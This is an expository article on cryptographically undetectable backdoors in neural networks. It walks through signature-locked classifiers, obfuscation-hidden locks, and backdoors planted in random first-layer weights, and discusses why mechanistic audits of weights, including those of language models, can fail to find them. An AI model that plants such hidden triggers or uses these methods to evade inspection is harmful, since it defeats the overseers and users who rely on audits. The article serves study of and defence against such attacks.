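# Cryptographically undetectable backdoors and what they mean for inspecting neural networks

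## What a backdoor is and what it means for one to be undetectable

A backdoor in a neural network is a hidden property that lets anyone who knows a secret change the network's output on inputs of their choice. On all other inputs, the network behaves normally. The trigger is the input that activates the backdoor, or the change that turns an ordinary input into one that does. Since 2017, researchers have built many backdoored networks and many detectors to find them. In 2022, a group of computer scientists proved, under standard assumptions from cryptography, that no efficient test can detect some backdoors, even if it reads all of the network's weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine what the network computes). People disagree about how much this result should worry those who hope to judge a network by inspecting it, and much of the disagreement is about what "undetectable"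 means.

### The bank and the loan classifier

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with the example of a bank that wants a classifier, a network that sorts inputs into categories, to approve or refuse loans. The bank lacks the staff and computers to train one, so it hires a company, which the paper calls Snoogle. Each input is a customer's name, age, income, address and desired loan amount. When the classifier arrives, the bank tests it on applications it has held back and finds as few errors as Snoogle promised.

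But Snoogle has built the classifier so that a tiny change to any application, say in the last digits of the requested amount, gets the loan approved. It can now sell a "profile-cleaning" service to people the bank would refuse. The bank's check misses this because the held-back applications are a sample of ordinary ones, which almost never contain the trigger by chance. The bank could look harder by feeding the classifier strange inputs or paying an expert to go through the weights.

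Before 2022, whether that would help depended largely on whether the latest published work was an attack or a defence. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, trained a street-sign network that mistook a stop sign with a sticker on it for a speed limit sign, and that lost less than 1% of its accuracy on clean images. They did this by poisoning the training data with mislabelled examples containing the trigger. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, found that poisoned examples stand out as statistical outliers in the network's internal representation of its training data. After they removed the outliers and retrained, triggered images fooled the network hardly more often than they fooled a clean one. Tan and Shokri (2019), in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, then got past the leading detectors of the day by also training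 the network to make its internal representations of triggered and clean inputs look alike. In 2020 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, began a long-running contest in which teams had to sort clean networks from backdoored ones. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) give its history in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*. Shortly before the 2022 proofs, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin were setting weights by hand and reporting backdoors without artifacts. Goldwasser and colleagues objected that this claim rested on beating existing defences rather than on a definition. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, said in Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* that the field reminded him of cryptography in the 1950s and 1960s, when people were building systems that worked without a theory of why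 they were secure. Ending the cycle of attacks and defences required a definition of undetectability that covers detectors nobody has written yet.

### The definitions

The definition starts from an honest training procedure, Train, which draws labelled examples from some source of data and returns a classifier h. For each input x, h outputs +1 (approve) or −1 (refuse). Because Train uses random numbers, two runs can return different classifiers. Train therefore defines a probability distribution over clean models, called the clean reference distribution.

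A backdoor is a pair of algorithms, (Backdoor, Activate), that work as follows:

- Backdoor is a second training procedure. It draws on the same source of data and returns a classifier ĥ together with a secret, the backdoor key bk.
- Activate takes an input x and the key, and returns a new input x′ within a small fixed distance γ of x, such that ĥ(x′) = −ĥ(x).

Snoogle runs Backdoor, delivers ĥ to the bank, keeps bk, and runs Activate once for each paying customer.

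The definition so far does not require the backdoor to be hidden. Goldwasser and colleagues add that (Backdoor, Activate) is undetectable *with respect to* Train if no efficient test can distinguish the classifiers that Backdoor returns from those that Train returns. The two main versions differ in what the test can use. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if this holds for tests that use only the classifier's outputs on chosen inputs. It is white-box undetectable if this holds even for tests that use a complete description of the classifier, including every weight and connection. Here the terms describe what the auditor can see, although security researchers often use them for what the attacker can see. The bank's error count is weaker than either kind of test because it is only a single average.

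Undetectability guarantees the bank that ĥ is about as accurate as h on ordinary data. If ĥ made noticeably more mistakes, counting mistakes would efficiently distinguish the two models, and the backdoor would be detectable. Triggers must therefore be extremely rare in ordinary data.

Undetectability is also defined relative to a particular training algorithm, Train. A backdoor is undetectable if the network containing it is indistinguishable from one that Train would have produced, so a theorem about an odd or unrealistic Train may have little bearing on the networks people use.

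### Advantage, distance and proof by reduction

To say how well a test A separates the two kinds of classifier, let A answer 1 for "backdoored" and 0 for "clean". Its distinguishing advantage is

| Pr[A(ĥ) = 1] − Pr[A(h) = 1] |,

the difference between how often it says "backdoored" of backdoored classifiers and of clean ones. The probabilities run over the random numbers used in training and in the test. A test that raises the alarm on 60% of backdoored classifiers and 10% of clean ones has an advantage of 0.5. A test that always raises the alarm catches every backdoor and has an advantage of zero. In the black-box version the formula is the same, but A can only query the classifier.

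Cryptographers state such results in terms of a security parameter n, a number the attacker can increase to make the backdoor harder to find. A test is efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Undetectability requires every efficient test to have a negligible advantage. An advantage is negligible if, for every polynomial p, it falls below 1/p(n) once n is large enough. For example, 2⁻ⁿ is negligible, but 1/n² is not, even though it also shrinks towards zero.

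The parameter constrains the attacker, because the inputs must be longer than n, at least when measured in bits. The trigger must have too many possible values for anyone to search through. Taken literally, the loan example fails this condition. If Snoogle could alter only the last four digits of the amount, the bank could try all 10,000 endings on a few dozen applications and notice that every refusal has an ending that reverses it.

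The difference between a negligible advantage and a merely vanishing one matters most when an auditor can examine many models from the same trainer. If a test has an advantage of ε on each model, pooling its verdicts on roughly 1/ε² models gives a nearly certain answer about the trainer. That takes about n² models if ε is 1/n, which is laborious but feasible by cryptographers' standards, and about 4ⁿ if ε is 2⁻ⁿ, which is infeasible. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) describes a backdoor for which the advantage is vanishing but not negligible. For a network with n inputs and a first layer of m units, the best test has an advantage of about √(m/n). Ignoring constants and logarithms, that is roughly 3% for a million inputs and a thousand units. An advantage that small is almost useless to an auditor with only one network to judge.

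Their result is stronger in another respect, since it holds against tests with unlimited computing power. It uses the total variation distance between the distributions of networks that the two training procedures produce. This distance is half the sum, over all possible networks, of the absolute difference between the probabilities that the two procedures give each network. For distributions with densities ρ₀ and ρ₁, it is ½∫|ρ₁(x) − ρ₀(x)| dx. It equals the largest distinguishing advantage that any test can have, however long the test runs, so no test works well when the distance is small.

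Two distributions are computationally indistinguishable if no polynomial-time test can tell them apart with more than a negligible advantage. Their total variation distance can still be close to 1. For example, suppose a program stretches a secret 200-digit seed into a million digits that look random. The program can produce only a tiny fraction of all million-digit strings, so a test that tried all 10²⁰⁰ seeds would almost never be wrong. Nobody can run that test, and if the program is a good one, every test that people can run does about as well as a coin flip. The white-box backdoors of 2022 are protected in this computational sense, because the evidence may be in the weights but would take too long to extract.

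How can anyone prove that *no* efficient test works, including tests that nobody has thought of? The method is reduction to a hardness assumption, an unproved but widely believed claim that a certain problem has no efficient solution. Suppose the problem is to look at a list of numbers and decide whether they are pure random noise or noise with a faint hidden pattern. Suppose also that somebody owns an efficient test A that tells backdoored classifiers from clean ones with an advantage of 0.1. Then the following procedure attacks the problem:

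1. Take the list and use it in place of the random numbers that the training procedure would normally generate.
2. Carry out the rest of the training honestly. If the list was pure noise, this is exactly what Train does, and the result is a clean classifier. If the list had the pattern, this is exactly what Backdoor does.
3. Give the classifier to A. Answer "noise" if A says "clean" and "pattern" if A says "backdoored".

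The procedure is efficient because training and A are both efficient, and it solves the problem we assumed was hard with the same advantage of 0.1. So either that assumption is false or A does not exist. The white-box constructions of 2022 rely on the assumed hardness of problems involving lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) and sparse PCA (finding a faint pattern that involves only a few coordinates of noisy data).

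Such a proof is a different kind of evidence from a detector's failure in an experiment, and it has different weak points. If someone finds a fast algorithm for the underlying problem, the guarantee no longer holds. The guarantee also describes what happens as n grows, so applying it to a network of fixed size requires estimating how much computation the best known attack would need. And step 2 works only if the honest procedure uses its random numbers as the proof assumes.

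### Backdoors and adversarial examples

Even an ordinarily trained network can be fooled by an adversarial example, which is an input that someone has altered slightly to make the network get it wrong. Gu and colleagues describe such examples as "bugs in non-malicious models", and one might ask what Snoogle gains by planting a backdoor when its customers could look for adversarial examples instead.

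A backdoor can give its owner an exclusive ability, since anyone with enough skill can search for an adversarial example but Activate needs the backdoor key. The definition above doesn't guarantee this exclusivity, because it requires only that the key work, not that everyone else fail. Bogdanov and colleagues, crediting Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn, point out that in one of the two white-box constructions of 2022, someone without the key can efficiently produce stronger adversarial examples than the key's owner can. Exclusivity therefore has to be proved separately from undetectability.

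A backdoor also lets the attacker change less of the input. Suppose the input has d bits and a classifier says "approve" when more than half of them are 1. In a random input, the number of 1s is usually within about √d of d/2, so about √d flips are enough to change the answer. *Backdoors in ML Models*, lecture notes by Vaikuntanathan, Choi and Wu (2026), uses a theorem of Talagrand to show more generally that if a classifier errs on even 1% of all inputs, almost every input is within about √d flips of an error. A planted backdoor can work with only about d^ε flips, where ε is any positive constant the attacker chooses. For a million bits, √d is 1,000, while d^ε with ε = 1/4 is about 32.

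The comparison slightly overstates the backdoor's advantage. Geometry guarantees that errors exist within a distance of √d, but a badly trained classifier may be fooled by far smaller changes. The geometric argument also covers only almost every input, while a backdoor is certain to work on every input it was built for. The argument assumes that the bits are independent of each other, which the pixels of a photograph are not.

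The difference with the widest consequences concerns robust training. Suppose Train is so good that its classifiers have no adversarial examples up to some size. If an undetectable backdoor exists for this Train, with triggers within that size, then some classifier ĥ has an adversarial example for every input, yet no efficient test can distinguish it from the robust classifiers. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that examining a finished classifier cannot certify that it is robust, and their argument also applies to training methods not yet invented. Checking that the trainer followed the prescribed steps on the prescribed data does not help either if the trainer also supplied the random numbers.

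### What a mechanistic auditor looks at

If the bank hired an expert to go through the weights, the expert would be doing mechanistic auditing, which means judging whether a model is safe by working out its internal computation. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) divides this kind of reverse engineering into three steps: splitting the network into parts, describing what each part does, and checking the description.

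An auditor can inspect a network's weights and its activations. Each layer of a simple network takes the numbers a from the layer before, multiplies them by a matrix of weights w, adds constants b and applies a fixed nonlinear function φ. The results, φ(wa + b), are the layer's activations. The weights stay the same after training, while the activations change with the input. An auditor who has the weights can compute the activations for any input she chooses, so she needs only the weights. If she also has a trusted earlier version of the model, she can subtract its weights from the current ones to see exactly how the later training changed each matrix. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) uses this difference.

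The auditor tries to reconstruct pathways from weights and activations. A pathway is the set of units, weights and directions through which a particular feature of the input affects the output. A direction is a fixed combination of activations that carries some piece of information. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) uses these concepts to look for backdoors in image networks, and offers a simple diagnostic that examines the weights directly. In the easiest pathway to imagine, which Gu and colleagues drew in 2017, one network classifies the image, a parallel network detects the trigger, and a final layer lets the second network override the first. An attacker usually cannot deliver this design because the customer has specified the architecture, so the weights that recognise the trigger must also serve the network's other functions.

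*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traced such a shared pathway in language models of three sizes, the largest with 24 billion weights. The models' makers had deliberately given them a harmless backdoor in which three particular Latin words make the model switch from English to French or German. Using activation patching, the team ran the model on an English text with a fake Latin trigger, replaced the output of one attention head (a component that moves information between positions in the text) with its average output under the real trigger, and measured how much more likely the French or German continuation became. They repeated this for every head and ranked the heads by their effect. Of the ten heads that mattered most for the trigger, between three and six were also among the ten that mattered most when the model was continuing a text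 already in French or German. Chance would give almost no overlap. An auditor who expected the backdoor to use separate components from the model's normal processing would have missed it.

The team knew the trigger, and their method depends on comparing runs with and without it, so an auditor who suspects a backdoor but doesn't have the trigger needs another approach. One option is to use a language model that answers questions about another network from its weights, including whether it has a backdoor. *Weight Oracles* (2026) describes such a model but leaves cryptographic backdoors to future work. Any audit, by a person or a program, that finishes in polynomial time and ends in a verdict of "clean" or "backdoored" is a test A in the sense of the definition, so a theorem that establishes white-box undetectability applies to it.

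### Three views

People who accept the theorems still disagree about what an auditor should do. Goldwasser and colleagues hold that inspection cannot rule out a backdoor, so anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer has to accept the risk. Khilar and others answer that the theorems concern planted backdoors, which an attacker builds in by design through the weights or the random numbers, and that learned backdoors, which ordinary training produces from poisoned data, leave traces an auditor can find. Others recommend defenses that don't depend on inspection, such as cleaning every network whether or not it looks suspicious. Or Zamir, a coauthor of the 2022 paper, compared this in Quanta Magazine to using hand sanitizer without first checking whether one's hands are dirty.

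## Backdoors triggered by a digital signature

Several constructions support the view that inspection cannot rule out a backdoor, and the simplest applies to any classifier. Goldwasser and colleagues add a digital signature check to the classifier. Anyone can examine this check, but only someone who holds a secret can pass it. Phones use the same kind of check to confirm that a software update comes from the manufacturer.

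### Digital signatures

A signature scheme consists of three algorithms:

- Gen produces a secret signing key sk and a public verification key vk.
- Sign takes sk and a message m, and returns a string of bits σ, the signature.
- Verify takes vk, m and σ, and either accepts or rejects.

The manufacturer keeps sk and builds vk into every phone. Each update arrives with a signature, and the phone installs the update only if Verify accepts. Copying the signature from a genuine update onto a fake one doesn't work, because the signature is valid only for the message it was made for.

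Cryptographers define security by imagining a forger who has vk and can request signatures on as many messages of her choice as she has time for. She wins if she then produces a valid message-signature pair that she did not receive, even if it is only a new signature on an old message. The scheme is strongly unforgeable if every efficient forger has only a negligible chance of winning. Such schemes exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. This is among the mildest hardness assumptions, since most of cryptography depends on it.

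Every message has a valid signature that is easy to recognise but infeasible to find without the secret key sk. A backdoor needs triggers with these same properties.

### The lock beside the classifier

Goldwasser and colleagues begin with a simpler backdoor that uses no signature. They divide the input's coordinates into n groups and pick a secret string of n bits, one for each group. Each bit specifies whether the number of non-negative coordinates in its group must be odd or even, and the backdoor is triggered when every group matches. An input chosen without knowledge of the string triggers it with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so the bank could test the classifier for years without triggering it. Someone who knows the string can make any input trigger the backdoor by changing the sign of at most one coordinate per group. But the string is written into the network, so anyone who reads it there can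 do the same. Someone with enough triggered inputs could also work out the string.

With a signature, the network no longer has to contain the secret. Suppose the input has d bits. The construction splits it into (w, y, σ), where σ is the last n bits, y is a single bit, and w is everything else. The backdoored classifier is

ĥ(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if Verify(vk, (w, y), σ) accepts, and h(w, y, σ) otherwise.

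Here h is the clean classifier and sk is the backdoor key. To trigger the backdoor on an input, the owner sets y to 0 for +1 (approve) or 1 for −1 (refuse), signs (w, y), and writes the signature into the last n positions. At most n + 1 bits change. The signature is tied to w, so each customer in the loan example would need a signature made for their own application.

The backdoored network is still a neural network, because layers of simple threshold units can carry out any computation on bits, including Verify. The verification runs in parallel with the original layers, and a final step selects which of the two results to output. Adding Verify need not make the network much deeper. The signer can include a transcript of the whole verification in the signature, which reduces Verify to many small checks that can run in parallel, followed by one unit that fires only if they all pass. With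 certain lattice-based signature schemes, four layers are enough, so a classifier that already has four or more layers keeps its depth.

### Why nobody else can find a trigger

The clean and backdoored classifiers disagree only on inputs that contain a valid signature. Suppose that somebody has an efficient method F that takes the complete description of ĥ, including every weight, and finds an input on which ĥ and h differ. A forger who has only the verification key could then proceed as follows:

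1. Train a clean classifier h with the ordinary training procedure.
2. Attach the verification circuit, with vk built in. This gives exactly the classifier that Backdoor would have delivered, because assembling it does not require sk.
3. Run F on the result and read the signature off the input that F finds.

She has forged a signature without the signing key. If the scheme is secure, F cannot exist.

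Black-box undetectability follows. Let A be an efficient test that can only query the classifier. Its queries to h and to ĥ get the same answers until it happens to submit an input with a valid signature, so

| Pr[A(ĥ) = 1] − Pr[A(h) = 1] | ≤ Pr[A submits a valid signature].

A forger can run A on a clean classifier, check each query with vk and stop at the first valid signature. The right-hand side is therefore no larger than the forger's chance of success, which is negligible. The argument assumes nothing about h, so the theorem holds for every training procedure, including ones designed to be robust.

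The problem is harder if Snoogle sells its service, because a customer could collect many triggered applications and try to work out how to make more. If she can't, the backdoor is non-replicable. She might still find ordinary adversarial examples without Snoogle's help, so the definition compares her with an outsider who has the full description of ĥ but no triggered inputs. The customer has the same description and can also have Snoogle trigger any inputs she chooses. Each of them tries to produce a pair of nearby inputs that ĥ classifies differently, and the customer may not reuse a triggered input she received. The backdoor is non-replicable if, for every efficient customer, some efficient outsider succeeds almost as often.

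As printed, the definition has a small gap. It bars the customer from reusing an old triggered input as the second member of her pair but not as the first, so she could win by submitting an old pair in reverse order. Barring reuse in both positions closes the gap, and the proof then works.

In the proof, the outsider simulates the whole sale himself. He generates his own pair of keys, replaces the verification key in ĥ with his, and runs the customer's method on this altered classifier. Whenever the method needs a triggered input, he makes one with his signing key. The pair that the method produces cannot contain a new valid signature, since that would be a forgery, so it must be an ordinary adversarial example. Such an example does not depend on the verification key, so it also works against the original ĥ. The outsider therefore does as well as the customer without buying any triggered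 inputs.

If h is robust, the planted triggers are the only adversarial examples ĥ has within the permitted distance. In that case, no one without sk can find a new adversarial example, however many they have seen.

### The circuit is there to be read

Vaikuntanathan and colleagues note that someone with the weights could inspect the verification circuit directly, so the backdoor is not white-box undetectable. Such an auditor only has to notice that part of the network checks signatures, which clean classifiers don't do, and can do so without finding an input on which ĥ and h differ. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the lattice-based version would look more like a naturally trained network than an arbitrary verification circuit would, but they could not prove this.

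An auditor who finds the circuit learns the verification key, which parts of the input the circuit uses, and how it overrides the classifier, but she still cannot produce an input that activates it. She can disable it by overwriting the coordinates that hold the signature with zeros or random bits before each input reaches the classifier, as Vaikuntanathan and colleagues propose. Further training is less reliable because most natural versions of the construction survive it.

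Draguns and colleagues (2024), in *Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits*, extended the idea to transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, by building cryptographic computations from the transformer's own components. They call the resulting backdoors unelicitable because even a defender who has all the weights cannot trigger them. Automated searches for bad behaviour before release would therefore miss the backdoors, as would some methods of formal verification. Draguns and colleagues also present experimental evidence that the backdoors withstand leading mitigation methods. The cryptographic guarantee covers only the difficulty of triggering the backdoors, which the researchers concede are not completely undetectable to someone who has the weights. They claim only that the backdoors can be harder to detect than some earlier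 designs.

Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, measured how a signature backdoor affects accuracy in image classification. They hid a message and its signature in the least significant bits of an image's pixels, where people cannot see the change. A decoder extracts both, and a verifier alters the classifier's output if the signature is valid. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, the network ResNet-18 was right on 92.26% of clean images and 0.80% of triggered ones. On ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, accuracy fell from 80.11% to 1.03%. When the hidden data was even one pixel out of place, the classifier performed normally.

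The signatures took up a lot of room. One made with the widely used Ed25519 scheme is 512 bits long, which fits into a CIFAR-10 image with its 3,072 colour values. One made with Dilithium2, a scheme designed to resist quantum computers, is about 19,000 bits long and fits only into the ImageNet images. The five short fields of a loan application would probably be too short for either. Decoding was also slow, taking up to 25.8 times as long as the classification itself with Dilithium2 and ResNet-18, although the ratio was lower for larger networks. This delay does not contradict the theorem, which covers only the classifier's outputs, but a customer who timed the classifier might become suspicious.

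The experiment is weaker than the 2022 construction in two ways. Its decoder and verifier are separate blocks connected to the network, so anyone who opened the package would see them. The signature also covers only a text chosen by the attacker and the image's true label, not the rest of the image. Someone who obtained one triggered image could therefore copy its hidden bits into another, and the signature would still be valid. Ngo and colleagues claim non-replicability, but the proof requires a signature tied to the particular input, as in the 2022 construction. They also propose benign uses for the same circuit, such as letting a model's owner prove that a stolen copy is theirs.

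The guarantee also depends on which signature scheme the attacker picks. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers testing their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the affected schemes, but said the findings do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred from a government warning issued that week that 256-bit elliptic curves, which Ed25519 relies on, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. He sees no new concern about ML-DSA, the standardised form of Dilithium. If he is right about Ed25519, anyone who can forge its signatures can also trigger a backdoor built on it. That could include an auditor, who would find the verification key in the network.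 The general theorem would still hold, because it needs only some secure signature scheme.

### Indistinguishability obfuscation

Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor could be both non-replicable and white-box undetectable. One natural approach is to keep the signature check and obfuscate the network to hide it.

Obfuscating a program means rewriting it so that it behaves the same but is hard to understand. Ideally, the rewritten code would reveal only what one could learn by running the program. Barak and colleagues proved in 2001 that no method can achieve this for all programs. *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026) describes indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) as the workable weaker goal that their proof did not rule out.

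Cryptographers usually define iO for circuits, which are networks of logic gates. An obfuscator iO takes a circuit C and returns another circuit, with two guarantees:

- iO(C) gives the same output as C on every input.
- If C₀ and C₁ have the same size and give the same output on every input, then iO(C₀) and iO(C₁) are computationally indistinguishable.

For example, one circuit might compute (a + b)² by adding and then squaring, and another might compute a² + 2ab + b² term by term. If the smaller circuit is padded with idle gates to match the larger one's size and both are obfuscated, no efficient test can determine which formula was used. Goldwasser and Rothblum proved in 2007 that efficient indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) hides as much as any obfuscation can. If some other circuit of similar size computes the same function and conceals a fact, the obfuscated circuit conceals it too.

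The second guarantee covers only circuits that agree on every input. A clean classifier and one with a signature lock disagree on the triggered inputs, so the guarantee does not apply to them, even though nobody without the key can find such an input. Goldwasser and colleagues judged that iO might make the backdoor harder to remove, but that its guarantees were too weak for white-box undetectability. Their definition also compares the delivered network with the output of Train. Ordinary training does not produce obfuscated circuits, so an obfuscated network would stand out even if nobody could tell what was inside it.

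### Hiding the lock

Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, worked around the mismatch between the two functions. They deal with the other problem by assuming that honest suppliers obfuscate their networks too. An honest supplier trains a network, converts it to a circuit C, applies iO, and converts the result back to a network. The conversions introduce small errors because a circuit handles numbers with a limited number of digits, but using more digits makes the errors as small as desired. A dishonest supplier does the same, but adds a lock to C before applying iO.

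The lock has an extra part, a pseudorandom generator G, which stretches a random seed of λ bits into 2λ bits that no efficient test can tell from random ones. The supplier picks a secret seed s*, computes r = G(s*), and builds r and a verification key vk into the circuit. It then splits each input into its most significant bits m and two strings, u and σ, taken from the least significant bits. The circuit with the lock is

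C_r(m, u, σ) = the supplier's chosen output if G(u) = r and Verify(vk, m, σ) accepts, and C's output otherwise.

To trigger the backdoor, the supplier sets u to s* and σ to a signature of m. Because u and σ occupy only the least significant bits, each number in the input changes very little.

A signature check alone would not have sufficed, because valid signatures always exist and C_r would always differ from C somewhere. The generator makes it possible to compare the lock with an almost identical one that nothing can open. The proof that no efficient test can tell iO(C_r) from iO(C) has three steps:

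1. **Replace r with a truly random string of 2λ bits.** No efficient test A can notice the change. If it could, running A on an obfuscated circuit built around a string of unknown origin would tell G's output from random bits, which the generator's security rules out.
2. **Observe that the lock is now dead.** There are 2^(2λ) strings of this length, but G has only 2^λ seeds and can produce at most 2^λ of them. A random r is therefore outside G's reach except with probability at most 2^(−λ). For λ = 128, that is about 3 in 10³⁹. If no seed produces r, the condition G(u) = r is never true, and C_r gives the same output as C on every input.
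3. **Apply iO.** The circuit with the dead lock and the clean circuit now compute the same function. Once both have the same size, iO guarantees that no efficient test can tell their obfuscated versions apart.

The backdoored network is therefore indistinguishable from one with a dead lock, which is indistinguishable from a clean one. A test's total advantage is at most the sum of the advantages from the separate steps, each of which is negligible. (The printed proof writes G(r) in the condition where the argument requires r itself.)

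The random string in the proof's intermediate step never appears in a network that a supplier would deliver. The proof needs it because iO hides the differences only between equivalent circuits, and the generator's security covers the remaining step. Kalavasis and colleagues explain why the generator could not be replaced by a hard logic puzzle that is solvable in the backdoored network and unsolvable in the clean one. Such puzzles are thought to be hard in the worst case, meaning that no efficient method solves all of them, but some test might still tell whether the particular puzzle the supplier used is solvable. The proof needs a problem that is hard for randomly chosen instances, and the generator provides one.

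The signature check is still useful because, without it, anyone who saw one triggered input would learn s* and could open the lock on every other input. The check means they would also need a new signature, so the backdoor is non-replicable for the same reason as before. The circuit that Kalavasis and colleagues describe contains only the public key and the string r, neither of which opens the lock. Non-replicability therefore doesn't require obfuscation, although they say it does because the secret key would otherwise be visible. Obfuscation instead prevents anyone from telling whether there is a lock.

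Kalavasis and colleagues extend the method to language models, where the delivered model contains an honest model and a malicious one. Text has no least significant bits, so the attacker has to hide the secret seed in the wording of the prompt, for instance in a pattern of deliberate typos. The researchers assume that a suitable way to hide it exists but do not build one. They also leave out the signature check, because a prompt doesn't divide neatly into a part to sign and a part to hold the signature. This version is white-box undetectable under their assumptions, but anyone who sees one trigger and can decode it can reuse it.

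### The clean models must be obfuscated too

The theorem compares obfuscated backdoored networks with obfuscated clean ones. Kalavasis and colleagues argue that honest companies have reasons to obfuscate, since published weights can expose trade secrets and private training data. They point out that Microsoft distributes Office as machine code, without the source. But machine code is far easier to analyse than the output of iO, and companies that publish a model's weights today publish the weights that training produced. A bank that expected an ordinary trained network and received an obfuscated one could reject it.

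Goldwasser and colleagues had made a similar point about earlier work by Moitra, Mossel and Sandon, who used obfuscation to disguise a model that is right on its training data and wrong on everything else. They noted that such a model does not look like anything that natural training algorithms output. Applying iO also requires the circuits to be of equal size, so honest suppliers would have to pad their clean circuits with enough idle gates to match one that contains a lock.

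Kalavasis and colleagues do not claim that the result applies to ordinary training, and they consider it unlikely that every training procedure has a white-box undetectable backdoor. But their theorem does imply that if a bank accepts obfuscated networks from a supplier it doesn't trust, no efficient inspection can rule out a backdoor, whatever training method the supplier used. Mechanistic auditing would be of little use in that case anyway, because obfuscation is meant to make the internal computation of clean networks unintelligible too.

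### How practical obfuscation is

Jain, Lin and Sahai showed in 2020 how to build iO from well-established hardness assumptions. Schneier (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation*, welcomed the result as a theoretical advance but said it was nowhere near practical, because simple calculations would take days and require enormous blocks of code.

The obfuscated circuit's size is guaranteed only to be bounded by some polynomial in the original's size, and that polynomial can grow very quickly. According to *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures*, the programs produced by one early line of constructions grew as the 10.92th power of the original size s, which later work reduced to s⁵. Even at s⁵, ignoring constant factors, a program of size 1,000 would grow to 10¹⁵. A more recent design, Diamond iO, replaces a computationally heavy recursive encryption step with simpler matrix operations.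 Shi, Ma and Dai, in *Quasilinear Indistinguishability Obfuscation via Propositional Proofs of Equivalence*, contrast provably secure iO, which has polynomial growth, with heuristic methods, which produce output only slightly more than proportional in size to the original program but lack the same proof of security.

PSE, a research group in the Ethereum cryptocurrency community, runs *Machina iO*, one of the most concrete efforts to make iO usable. The project's 2026 roadmap, marked 10% complete, scheduled the obfuscation of programs with at least 64 input bits for the third quarter of the year. PSE described this as the first practical iO beyond "lookup-table scale", the range in which one could list the output for every input. An Ed25519 signature is 512 bits long, eight times the 64-bit target, and a CIFAR-10 image contains about 25,000 bits. The design also depends on newer lattice assumptions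 that are less tested than those behind the 2020 result, and the roadmap calls for outside cryptanalysis of them.

Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical. They leave open whether heuristic obfuscation could yield a practical version, and whether a cryptographic tool weaker than iO could hide the lock.

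## Backdoors hidden in the random weights of one-layer networks

Kalavasis and colleagues' obfuscated backdoors are white-box undetectable only if honest suppliers obfuscate their networks too. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues had already built backdoors without that condition for two simple kinds of network. Honest training fills the first layer of these networks with random numbers and never changes them, so an attacker can hide a pattern in the numbers without adding anything to the network.

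Both constructions follow the same template:

1. Take a training algorithm that draws its first-layer weights at random from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution.
2. Find a second distribution that no efficient test can tell from the first, but that contains a pattern someone with a secret can exploit.
3. Draw the weights from the second distribution, then follow the algorithm honestly on the honest data.

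The proof is a reduction like those described earlier, with the weights as the list of numbers. Anyone can run the rest of the training on a given list, so a test that could distinguish backdoored networks from clean ones could also distinguish the two distributions. Snoogle could therefore hand over the training data with the network without exposing the backdoor. A proof that Snoogle ran the right algorithm would help the bank only if it also covered how the random numbers were generated.

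### Random Fourier features

Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced random Fourier features in 2007 as a cheap substitute for kernel methods, which classify an input by its similarity to the training examples. Their method passes each input x through m random waves, called features:

φᵢ(x) = cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)).

Here gᵢ is a vector of d independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, gᵢ·x is its inner product with the input, and bᵢ is a random number between 0 and 1. The quantity gᵢ·x + bᵢ is the phase, measured in turns. Whole turns make no difference to the cosine, so phases of 0.3 and 1.3 give the same feature. The classifier is

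h(x) = sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)).

Training sets only the weights wᵢ, while gᵢ and bᵢ stay as drawn. Nearby inputs have similar phases and therefore similar features. The average of φᵢ(x)φᵢ(x′) over many features is close to ½exp(−2π²‖x − x′‖²), where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the inputs. At a distance of 0.5, this is less than 1% of its value at distance zero, so the classifier treats inputs that far apart as almost unrelated.

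### Gaussian pancakes

The attacker needs vectors that look Gaussian but contain a pattern. They come from a relative of learning with errors (LWE), a problem that Oded Regev introduced in 2005. In LWE, one tries to recover a secret list of numbers from linear equations whose right-hand sides are slightly wrong, using arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock. School algebra would be enough if there were no errors, but nobody knows an efficient method that works with them, and much of post-quantum cryptography depends on there not being one.

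Bruna, Regev and colleagues (2020), in *Continuous LWE*, replaced the whole numbers with Gaussian ones. The solver receives many pairs (y, z), where y is a Gaussian vector with k coordinates. The solver must decide whether every z is a random number between 0 and 1, or every z is the fractional part of y·s plus a small error, for some secret vector s.

Keeping only the pairs in which z is very close to ½, and then discarding z, turns this into a problem about vectors alone. If z was random, it was independent of y, so the remaining vectors are ordinary Gaussians. If z depended on the secret, the remaining vectors all have y·s close to a half-integer such as −1.5, 0.5 or 7.5. They therefore lie in thin parallel slices perpendicular to s and 1/‖s‖ apart, where ‖s‖ is the length of s. Researchers call this distribution "Gaussian pancakes" because of these slices. A test that could distinguish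 pancakes from ordinary Gaussian vectors would solve the original problem.

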